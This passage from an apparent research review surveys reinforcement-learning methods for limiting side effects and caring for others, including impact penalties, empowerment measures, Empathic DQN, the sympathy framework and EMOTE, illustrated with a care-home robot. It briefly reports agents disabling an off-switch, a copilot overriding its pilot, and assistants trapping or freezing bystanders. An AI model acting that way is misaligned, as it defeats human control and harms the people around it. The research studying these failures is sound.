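The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one that lets somebody switch it off. A version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. The full version, with a model for planning ahead, passed all five tests, including the off-switch test and one that required it not to bump into a person. The designer still has to choose *λ*. When it was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so ended the episode and left it unable to pursue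 any other goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust *λ* while the agent runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for how well it could carry out a future task, averaged over many possible tasks. By itself, this reward brings back the sushi problem, since the agent could do more tasks if the dish were left uneaten. To prevent this, the agent gets credit for a task only as far as it could also have achieved it had it done nothing until then. In a deterministic environment, the credit for task *i* is min(*V*ᵢ(*s*), *V*ᵢ(*b*)), where *V*ᵢ measures how well the agent could do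 the task from a given state, *s* is the current state, and *b* is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing.

An exact version of this agent left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other environments. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state failed in two of those three, where the task required irreversible actions. The exact version ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

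All three remedies measure what the acting agent itself can still do. Suppose the care-home robot leaves the trolley in front of the garden door but could roll it away in one step. The penalty is tiny because the trolley hardly affects what the robot can do later, but a resident who cannot move it can no longer get to the garden.

### Counting what others can expect

*Be Considerate*, which appeared in its final form in 2022, adapts the future-task method to other agents' abilities. The acting agent does its task first. Then others use the same environment, following fixed policies it cannot influence, like students who use a kitchen one after another. On every step, the agent receives *α*₁ times its own task reward. On the step that ends its task, it also receives

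*γ* × *α*₂ × *F*(*s*′)

where *s*′ is the state it leaves behind and *F* summarises how well others can do from there. The numbers *α*₁ and *α*₂ are called caring coefficients. If *α*₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if *α*₁ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. The designers therefore give it a set of possible value functions *V* for whoever comes next, each with a probability *P*(*V*). The researchers propose three rules for calculating *F*:

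- Expected return: Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′).
- Worst case: the lowest *V*(*s*′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- No credit for improvements: Σ *P*(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)), where *s*₀ is the state at the start.

Suppose three care workers share a hoist for lifting residents. They need 5, 5 and 3 steps to reach it, lose 1 point per step, and are equally likely to need it next. The robot can leave the hoist where it is or move it to place A or place B:

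| Position of the hoist | Steps for each worker | Expected return | Worst case | No credit for improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5, 5, 3 | −4.33 | −5 | −4.33 |
| Place A | 1, 1, 8 | −3.33 | −8 | −6.00 |
| Place B | 4, 4, 4 | −4.00 | −4 | −4.67 |

If the robot's own costs don't count, the expected-return rule picks place A, the worst-case rule picks place B, and the no-credit rule leaves the hoist alone. Place B is more equal and lowers the average, but it adds a step for the third worker, and under the no-credit rule the other two workers' gains cannot offset that.

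The robot's own effort can change the outcome. Suppose it needs 2 extra steps to carry the hoist to place A, and *α*₁ is 1. Under the expected-return rule, the move improves *F* by 1 point, so without discounting the robot carries the hoist there only if *α*₂ is above 2.

The same three value functions could describe one worker whose plans are uncertain. Place A would then be a sensible bet on her behalf. With three workers, it saves two of them 4 steps each but makes the third take 5 more. The expected-return rule treats the two situations alike, although many people would see a moral difference. The worst-case rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely each value function is, so a worker who needs the hoist once a year could determine where it stands every day.

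The no-credit rule doesn't rule out harm either. The preprint of *Be Considerate* notes that an agent might still cause side effects and do just enough good to balance them. For example, the robot could move a worker's hoist two steps further away and her trolley two steps closer. Her return and the robot's reward would both stay the same.

If the designers can tell the others apart, they can give each person a separate caring coefficient, or base *F* on whoever has the lowest expected return. The preprint also covers agents that act at the same time, where the acting agent receives a share of the others' expected rewards at every step. This gives it a reason to put back a tool it has finished with instead of carrying it for its whole shift.

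### Kitchens, keys and fences

The researchers compared three reward functions in a simulated kitchen. The first contained only the task reward. The second added a term based on the future-task method, which valued the next agent's task as if the acting agent were going to do it itself. The third was the considerate reward, with the expected-return rule and both coefficients set to 1. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, followed by those for the next agent:

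| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, one extra step closes the fridge and saves the remaining ingredients, and either augmented reward is enough to make the agent take it. The two rewards lead to different behavior when the acting agent and the next agent have different abilities. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy and needs a disinfected kitchen, which takes two steps, while an agent without the allergy needs only a clean one, which takes one. In Salt, a tall agent that plans for itself puts the salt on the top shelf, where the next agent takes longer to reach it. In Cookies, the acting agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent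 two steps.

In all four cases, the considerate agent had the next agent's exact value function. The results therefore show that its reward produces the right behaviour when this information is correct, but they do not show that an agent could obtain it.

In Craft-World, another environment, two agents take turns to make a box in a factory that has only one key. When *α*₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second cannot make anything. When *α*₂ is small and positive, the first agent returns the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. As *α*₂ rises further, the first agent starts carrying materials to the factory for the second. The first agent then loses more reward than the second gains, so their average reward falls.

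This follows from the formula. With one other agent, no discounting, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ both set to 1, the acting agent maximises the sum of the two agents' returns. Raising *α*₂ above 1 cannot increase that sum.

The garden example, in which the owner loses 20 points for each trespass, shows the same effect. If the acting agent gives her a coefficient of 1, it walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to walk round as well. Preventing the third agent's trespass is worth 20 points to the acting agent in the first case and 200 in the second, so the higher coefficient leads it to give up 50 points to prevent a 20-point loss.

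### When caring goes wrong

The researchers list several limitations of their method. If the value functions are wrong, the agent may fail to accommodate people or even harm them. Different agents' returns may also be on very different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to choose.

The agent may also never finish, like the linen robot with the enormous penalty, because it receives the reward for others' welfare only when its task ends, and this reward can be negative. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, its discount factor is 0.9, *α*₂ is 1, and the others' expected return is −20 whatever it does. It loses 19 points if it finishes on the next step, but only 10 if it stands still for ever. The researchers prove that without discounting, the agent will always finish if it is able to and loses points on every step, because waiting for ever would lose it infinitely many points.

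A designer can make a caring coefficient negative. The agent then earns more reward when others do worse, and its knowledge of their value functions helps it harm them. Even with positive coefficients, a designer can favour some people over others.

### Keeping others' options open

A designer who doesn't know how other agents value their goals may still know what those agents can do. *Be Considerate* has a variant for this case that uses options, which are ready-made skills such as fetching a parcel. An option consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states where it can start. The acting agent's extra reward is *α*₂ times the probability that the next agent's option can start in the state the acting agent leaves behind.

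In the researchers' example, five other agents may want to fetch a package from a locked mail room. The acting agent has to leave the key in one of three places:

| Place for the key | Agents who can reach it | Chosen when *α*₂ is |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, the nearest | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 4 of 5 | 5 |
| Common area, the farthest | 5 of 5 | 25 |

Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area raises the probability by 0.2. That increase is worth 1 step to the agent when *α*₂ is 5 and 5 steps when it is 25, so a larger coefficient makes the agent accept more inconvenience. But with equal probabilities, the method treats every option as equally worth preserving. The researchers give the example of a deer that has the option of eating the vegetables in a garden. They suggest giving such options negative weights, but a designer needs to know something about people's goals to choose those weights.

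### Empowerment

Empowerment goes further and needs no list of skills. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. The formula for empowerment in state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*_T | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*_T | *s*) = *H*(*S*_T | *s*) − *H*(*S*_T | *A*, *s*)

*A* is a sequence of actions and *S*_T is the state *T* steps later. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and *I* is mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

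For example, suppose a resident is in a lift with buttons for four floors. If the lift works, her choice of button determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a fault sends her to a random floor whichever button she presses, there are still 2 bits of uncertainty about her destination, but knowing which button she pressed doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so her empowerment is zero.

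Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an assistant's reward. They tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and only the assistant can move them. They compared it with assistants that tried to infer where the person wanted to go. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

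| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

When inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence. Maximising the person's empowerment was slower but avoided this problem. So inferring the goal works better when the assistant knows the likely goals, and empowerment is more useful when it doesn't know them.

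Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a copilot program that could not see the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the researchers used a rough substitute, the spread of final positions in ten random simulations. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the extra term. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the term made parts of the task easier. They reported a greater sense of control with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

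When the weight on empowerment was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, probably because a craft can reach more places from the air than it can once it has landed. Reaching a goal often means giving up other options, so an assistant that only protects options can stop a person from reaching it.

#### Helpers that only watch

To calculate empowerment, an assistant needs a simulator and a list of the actions the person can take. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, propose simpler measures of "choice" that a helper can in principle estimate by observation:

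- Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of its state after those steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

Entropic choice leaves out the second half of the empowerment formula, so the faulty lift would score 2 bits, the same as the working one. The two measures agree in a deterministic world if both use the agent's actual behaviour.

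Franzmeyer and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, found that keeping an agent's options open can conflict with helping it reach its goal. In one test, an apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, where an agent has few places to go. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave future choice a high weight blocked the other agent at the entrance. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way and, in another test, held a door open.

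In a foraging game, the partner earned nearly as much with this helper as with one trained directly on the partner's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded another agent from its pursuers and did better than helpers that shared that agent's reward. The researchers think this is because choice gives feedback at every step, while the shared reward mostly arrives when the pursuers catch someone. In both games, however, they calculated immediate choice from the other agent's actual policy instead of estimating it. A helper in a care home couldn't do this because it wouldn't have direct access to how a resident makes decisions.

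*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) made empowerment practical in larger environments. It uses *effective* empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour instead of the maximum over all possible behaviour. A neural network can estimate this from experience by learning which future states tend to follow which actions. The method beat earlier ones in a harder version of the block-moving task and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

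They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. Because the average is taken over everything the person might want, the bound doesn't guarantee any reward for what a particular person wants.

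Effective empowerment can also understate the options of people with firm habits. If the resident always presses the button for the ground floor, knowing which button she pressed adds no information. Her effective empowerment in the lift is then zero, although the lift works perfectly. Immediate choice has the same weakness.

#### Counting options without knowing which ones matter

All these measures ignore which states a person cares about. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when an agent replaces one set of reachable states with another of the same size. If the care-home robot blocked the garden door and opened an equally large storeroom, the resident's empowerment might not change. *Be Considerate* similarly objects that empowerment may respond to features of the environment that nobody wants to control.

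An assistant can partly avoid this problem by leaving decisions to the person. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to a coding assistant based on a language model. A second language model estimates the predictability of the programmer's next stretch of text. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch that stays above a set level of predictability and then stop. The programmer makes the design decisions and doesn't have to write the routine text.

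Ordinary training on human preferences may instead reward an AI assistant for disempowering its users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests preference models, which score an assistant's replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could weaken a user's control over their own life or judgment. The preference model sometimes scored such replies above better ones, possibly because people like them in the short term. The researchers suggest building preference models that take empowerment into account. The prompts were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

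*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates the AI agent's own empowerment, as a sign of how capable it is. A high score implies nothing about how empowered the people around the agent are.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that empowers one person may take power from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study a grid world with an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. They define the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

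They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

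A more powerful assistant was not always worse for the bystander, but the choice of objective made the most difference when the assistant was most powerful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to freeze anyone.

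The assistants caused harm in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the episode. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and waited in the gap. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This last case counts as harm only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The percentages therefore mix active harm with failure to help. A comparison with no assistant would have separated them.

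One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

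A sum has another drawback, because it allows a large gain for one person to make up for a severe loss to another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design a measure that limits such trades. They begin with the probability *C* that a person will attain a given goal, discounted for delay. The person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum runs over a wide range of possible goals. Somebody who can be certain of attaining any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person has 0 bits. The square makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones.

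They then combine the power of everyone affected:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

The parameter *ξ* sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. Suppose *ξ* is 1 and two residents have 3 bits of power each, so *P* is 2. If the robot's actions left them with 6 bits and 1 bit, the sum of their power would rise from 6 to 7, but *P* would fall to about 0.96. If one resident drops from 3 bits to 2, no gain for the other can bring *P* back to 2.

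This measure also accounts for what people can do in practice. Suppose a keypad locks the garden door, and the resident with dementia cannot remember the code. Ordinary empowerment counts the garden as reachable, because some sequence of buttons opens the door. Heitzig and Potham's robot instead uses a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, and that model can include the fact that she forgets the code. Opening the door for her would then increase her power.

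Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves the experiments to a companion paper. They assume the robot already has a model of its environment and of human behaviour. The robot does not need to know which goal the resident has, but it does need to know how she would pursue each goal she might have. If she has forgotten the code but the model predicts that she will use it, the robot will treat the garden as accessible to her and leave the door shut.

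## Inferring what another wants and how much to care

Heitzig and Potham's robot protects a resident's options without knowing which one she would choose. If it knew she wanted to sit in the garden, it could open the garden door. To act on her wishes, a robot has to estimate what she wants and decide how much weight to give her wishes relative to its own task.

An agent can infer what another wants without caring about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their own internal state in balance. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state. For others, a partner's distress also worsened their own state. Only the second group helped their partners. Similarly, in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), back-and-forth interaction does not develop when an agent only predicts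 its partner, but appears once the agent also gives weight to the partner's outcomes.

### Imagining yourself in the other's place

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, start from the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you. Their agent, Empathic DQN, learns an ordinary Q-function for its own reward. After each move it also constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and uses its own Q-function to judge how good that position would be. It then trains a second Q-function, *Q*_emp, towards the target

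β [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)] + (1 − β) γ max *Q*(*s*′_swap, *a*′)

and takes the action with the highest *Q*_emp. The selfishness weight β is a fixed number. At 1 the agent considers only itself, and at 0 it considers only the other.

Suppose a robot can push past a cat or wait for it to move. Pushing past is worth 10 to the robot and leaves the cat in a position the robot would value at 2. Waiting is worth 8 to the robot and leaves the cat in a position worth 7. With β at 0.5, pushing past scores 6 and waiting scores 7.5, so the robot waits. It pushes past only if β is above about 0.71.

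Bussmann and colleagues tested the method with a robot and a cat in a small grid world. The robot earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. The more selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived more easily, because the cat was the only danger. The less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

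In a second test, the robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human who moved at random. The first battery was worth 1 point to whoever took it, the second 0.9, and so on. The split was most equal when β was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

Both tests suit the method, because the robot and its neighbour have the same needs. The linen robot's needs differ from the resident's. It has never slept, so being woken has never lowered its return. If it imagines itself in the resident's bed, it will find nothing wrong with a noisy corridor, and it may judge her better off if her bed is near the linen cupboard. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. They mention a "platinum rule" of treating others as *they* would like, which would require the robot to learn what others want.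 They also programmed the imagined swap of places by hand, and the robot could perform it even when the cat was out of sight.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested Empathic DQN on a rescue task. The agent can free a person trapped in a large vat by smashing it, but earns points only for reaching its own goal quickly. The agent can also get trapped in a vat, so it has some experience of the person's situation. Even so, Empathic DQN rescued people reliably only when the vat was close to its shortest route, and did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

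Tong and colleagues replaced the agent's own Q-function with a set of Q-functions for random rewards, as Turner and colleagues had done to limit side effects. The agent gets extra reward if its action raises the average of these values from the other's position, compared with doing nothing, and is penalized for side effects. In each of the four environments where someone was trapped, it rescued them in at least 99.5% of episodes. Without the extra reward and the penalty, it did so in 98.7% of episodes in the one where the vat blocked its shortest route, but in at most 3.5% in the other three.

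The random rewards work because being trapped is bad for almost any goal. They keep the agent from assuming that the person shares its task, but they contain no information about what the person wants. They also rely on the agent's own experience, so they would not help a sleeping resident.

### The sympathy framework

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, estimate the other agent's reward from its behaviour and let β change with the situation. Their method has seven steps, which run together during training:

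1. **Predict the other's choices.** A network gives every action a score, *Q̂*_other(*s*, *a*), and learns to give the highest scores to the actions the other agent takes.
2. **Turn the scores into rewards.** Subtracting the discounted value of what follows from an action's score leaves its immediate reward: *R̂*_other = *Q̂*_other(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q̂*_other(*s*′, *a*′). The program then fits a weight to each feature on a short list, such as "the door opens".
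3. **Rescale.** It multiplies the inferred weights by a constant *L*, so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the learner's own reward weights.
4. **Learn selfish values.** A separate Q-function, *Q*_self, estimates the learner's return if it cared only about itself.
5. **Compare prospects.** Let *D*(*s*′) be the other's best expected return from the next state minus the learner's own, max *Q̂*_other(*s*′, *a*′) − max *Q*_self(*s*′, *a*′). The program divides this by the largest gap, in either direction, that any of the learner's available actions could have produced: ρ = *D*(*s*′) / max |*D*|.
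6. **Set the selfishness weight.** β = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*c*ρ)), where the designer chooses *c*.
7. **Mix the rewards.** *R*_symp = β*R*_own + (1 − β)*L**R̂*_other.

The learner acts on a third Q-function, trained on *R*_symp. The formula in step 6 is a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If an action leaves both agents with equal prospects, β is 0.5. β falls if the action leaves the other much worse off than the learner, so that the other's reward counts for more, and rises if it leaves the learner much worse off.

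Suppose the care-home robot comes to the garden door, where a resident is waiting. If it carries on, its expected return is 8 and hers is 1, a gap of −7. If it opens the door, its return is 7 and hers is 6, a gap of −1. With *c* at 1, ρ is −1 for carrying on, so β is 0.27. For opening the door, ρ is about −0.14 and β is 0.46, so the robot gives her reward more weight when it is about to carry on without letting her through.

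This avoids fixing a caring coefficient in advance, but the formula has two odd consequences. Because ρ is a ratio, β would be the same if every number in the example were a hundred times smaller, so a trivial inequality can change the weights as much as a serious one. The formula also compares the two agents with each other, not with how each would have fared otherwise, so a resident whose prospects are always better than the robot's gets less than half the weight, even when the robot's action harms her. Comparing the agents this way assumes that their values are on similar scales.

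### Pac-Man and the ghost

Senadeera and colleagues first tested the framework in Pac-Man, with a single ghost as the other agent. The ghost hunted Pac-Man with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved at random. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet, 100 for winning and 50 for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet, and lost 500 if the ghost killed him.

These are the figures for the smallest maze with *c* at 1. The last column applies the mixing formula to the two events, ignoring any other features active at the same time:

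| Event | Pac-Man's reward | Ghost's inferred weight, rescaled | β | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man harms the ghost | +50 | −290 | 0.27 | −198 |
| The ghost kills Pac-Man | −500 | +28 | 0.86 | −426 |

In the first row, Pac-Man's share is 0.27 × 50 = 13.5 and the ghost's is 0.73 × (−290) = −211.7, so harming the ghost no longer gives a positive mixed reward. With a constant β, the mixed reward would be positive only if β were above about 0.85. A constant 0.5 would also deter harm, with a mixed reward of −120, but it would reduce the penalty for dying to −236. The changing weight lets Pac-Man consider the ghost without becoming careless about dying.

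The β of 0.86 doesn't fit the formula. If the division in step 5 is exact, ρ lies between −1 and 1, so with *c* at 1, β must be between 0.27 and 0.73. A β of 0.86 requires a ρ of about 1.8. This is probably because the program calculates the largest possible gap from a learned model that predicts the result of each action. If the model doesn't predict Pac-Man's death, the actual gap can exceed the largest predicted one. The error made Pac-Man more careful here, but in another situation it could make an agent more selfish than the designer intended.

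In all three mazes, the sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and still won at a high rate. He also won more often and earned more reward than the selfish one. Senadeera and colleagues suspect he had a simpler policy to learn, because he could avoid the ghost whether or not the power pellet was active. Some constant values of β also led to frequent wins and little harm, but a designer would have to find them by trial and error. Changing *c* made little difference unless it was 0, which fixes β at 0.5.

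The inferred rewards are less plausible than the results. The ghost spent most of its time hunting Pac-Man, yet its weight for catching him was only 28, while its weight for an ordinary step was −257. With β at 0.5, each uneventful step lowers Pac-Man's reward by about 129 points. This gave him a strong reason to end the game quickly, which may have contributed to his higher win rate. Harming the ghost, at −198, was also only about 70 points worse than an uneventful step, a much weaker deterrent than it would be if uneventful steps carried no penalty.

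### Opening a door for someone else

In two further games, each agent collected pellets of its own colour, and only the learner could open a door, at a cost of 1 point. In Gridworld 1, the other agent was locked in. In Gridworld 2, it could move around, but one of its pellets was behind the door. The method inferred these weights for the other agent:

| Feature | Gridworld 1 | Gridworld 2 |
|---|---|---|
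| The other eats one of its pellets | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| The learner eats one of its own pellets | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Door | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Step | −1.9 | −4.2 |

In Gridworld 1, β for opening the door was 0.29 when *c* was 1, so the mixed reward was 0.29 × (−1) + 0.71 × 10.8, or about 7.4 points. The learner opened the door and still collected its own pellets. A selfish learner had no incentive to help.

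In Gridworld 2, the method got the sign of the door's weight wrong. The other agent might be anywhere when the door opened, so its behaviour showed no immediate benefit. Opening the door had a mixed reward of about −1.6, but the learner still opened it, though somewhat less often than in Gridworld 1. The correct, positive weight on the other agent's pellets partly made up for the error, because that agent could reach its last pellet only through the door.

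The negative weight on the learner's own pellets did more damage. Each pellet was worth 10 points to the learner and −3.3 to the other agent, so eating one gave a positive mixed reward only if β was above about 0.25. A higher *c* pushes β closer to 0 or 1. When *c* was 5, β in Gridworld 2 was 0.01 both for opening the door and for the other agent's pellets. If β fell that low for the learner's own pellets, eating them gave a negative mixed reward. Raising *c* led the learner to open the door more often but win less often. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the drop in wins to the negative weight combined with a low β, and they recommend setting *c* to 1.

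The other agent had no evident reason to mind what happened to the learner's pellets. The 2023 preprint of *EMOTE* describes later versions of these games in which every method inferred a weight close to zero for these pellets. The inferred weight of −3.3 is therefore probably an error. A care-home robot that made a similar error might infer that a resident dislikes it delivering linen, and neglect this work to avoid upsetting her.

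### Translating the other's situation

*Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022) distinguishes sympathy, which identifies another's goals, from empathy, which maps the other's situation onto oneself. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. If you love chocolate and dislike liquorice, you may not understand someone's pleasure in liquorice until you imagine it is chocolate.

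EMOTE does this with an "imagination network", which alters the state the other agent sees until the learner, using its own Q-function, would choose the action the other took. If the other agent walks towards red pellets and the learner likes green ones, the network can recolour the pellets. Its training minimises

(1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (difference between the real and imagined states)

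The second part keeps the changes small, so a person can see what the network has swapped in the imagined state. The learner then calculates the other's reward as in step 2 of the sympathy framework. Because the values come from the learner's own Q-function, they are roughly on its own scale and need no rescaling.

Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE inside the sympathy framework, replacing the part that models the other agent. The two assistive games resemble the gridworlds above. In the two adversarial games, stepping on a button lets the learner harm the other agent for a while and earn a reward for it. One version of EMOTE alters the state feature by feature, and the other alters the whole image:

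| Game and measure | Selfish | Original sympathy framework | EMOTE, features | EMOTE, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Assistive 1: won | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Assistive 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Assistive 2: won | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1: other harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial 1: won | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
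| Adversarial 2: other harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial 2: won | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The original framework seems to have worked less well here than in Pac-Man. It barely reduced harm in the first adversarial game, where it failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and it won far less often than the selfish learner in both adversarial games. EMOTE won more often than the original framework, but still clearly less often than the selfish learner in the second adversarial game. Many of these rates have margins of 0.10 to 0.15 either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

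EMOTE's best result on the door may be partly due to a mistake by its imagination network. In the second assistive game, the other agent headed for the door much as the learner headed for its own pellets, and the network sometimes turned the button in front of the door into one of the learner's pellets. A hand-written translation swapped the pellet colours correctly and hid the button, but the learner using it opened the door at a rate of only 0.19. Treating the door as something the other agent wanted for itself was, strictly speaking, wrong, but it probably made the learner more helpful.

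### Relaxing the assumptions

The sympathy framework assumes that there is one other agent, whose policy never changes. It also assumes that the learner can see the other agent's state and actions, and that both agents' rewards depend on the same features. None of these assumptions is safe to make in a care home, where many people come and go, change their minds and care about things that the robot's features don't include.

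EMOTE loosens two of these assumptions. It doesn't need a common list of weighted features, but whatever one agent values must have a counterpart that the other values about as much. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that it will work badly if the other's goals are more complex than the learner's or have nothing in common with them, which is largely true of a resident and a linen robot. EMOTE can also model several others, with a separate imagination network for each. In a game with two other agents, a selfish learner took an average of 2.38 pellets from one and 1.66 from the other. With the image version of EMOTE, these fell to 1.75 and 1.08, and the learner's win rate hardly changed (0.93 against 0.95). But an older inference method, relative entropy, did nearly as well, with 1.90 and 1.26 pellets and a win rate of 0.94.

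#### Real people and a vast number of goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed partner with real people. It used an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. In this version, the person builds a house from blocks in a simplified Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

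An ordinary reinforcement learner did badly at helping a person build a house. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a participant removed one wrong block, the assistant often removed the others like it.

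These results are the strongest evidence that a learner can infer what a real person wants in a complicated setting. However, the assistant learned to predict plans from training houses whose plans the researchers knew, and nobody has a comparable record of what care-home residents want. The assistant also has no task of its own, so the experiment doesn't test how much it should care about the person's goals. Laidlaw and colleagues did try rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

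#### Several learners with different values

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also uses the golden rule, but in groups where every agent is learning. Each agent trains a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees the others do, to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method doesn't need to assume that the others act sensibly.

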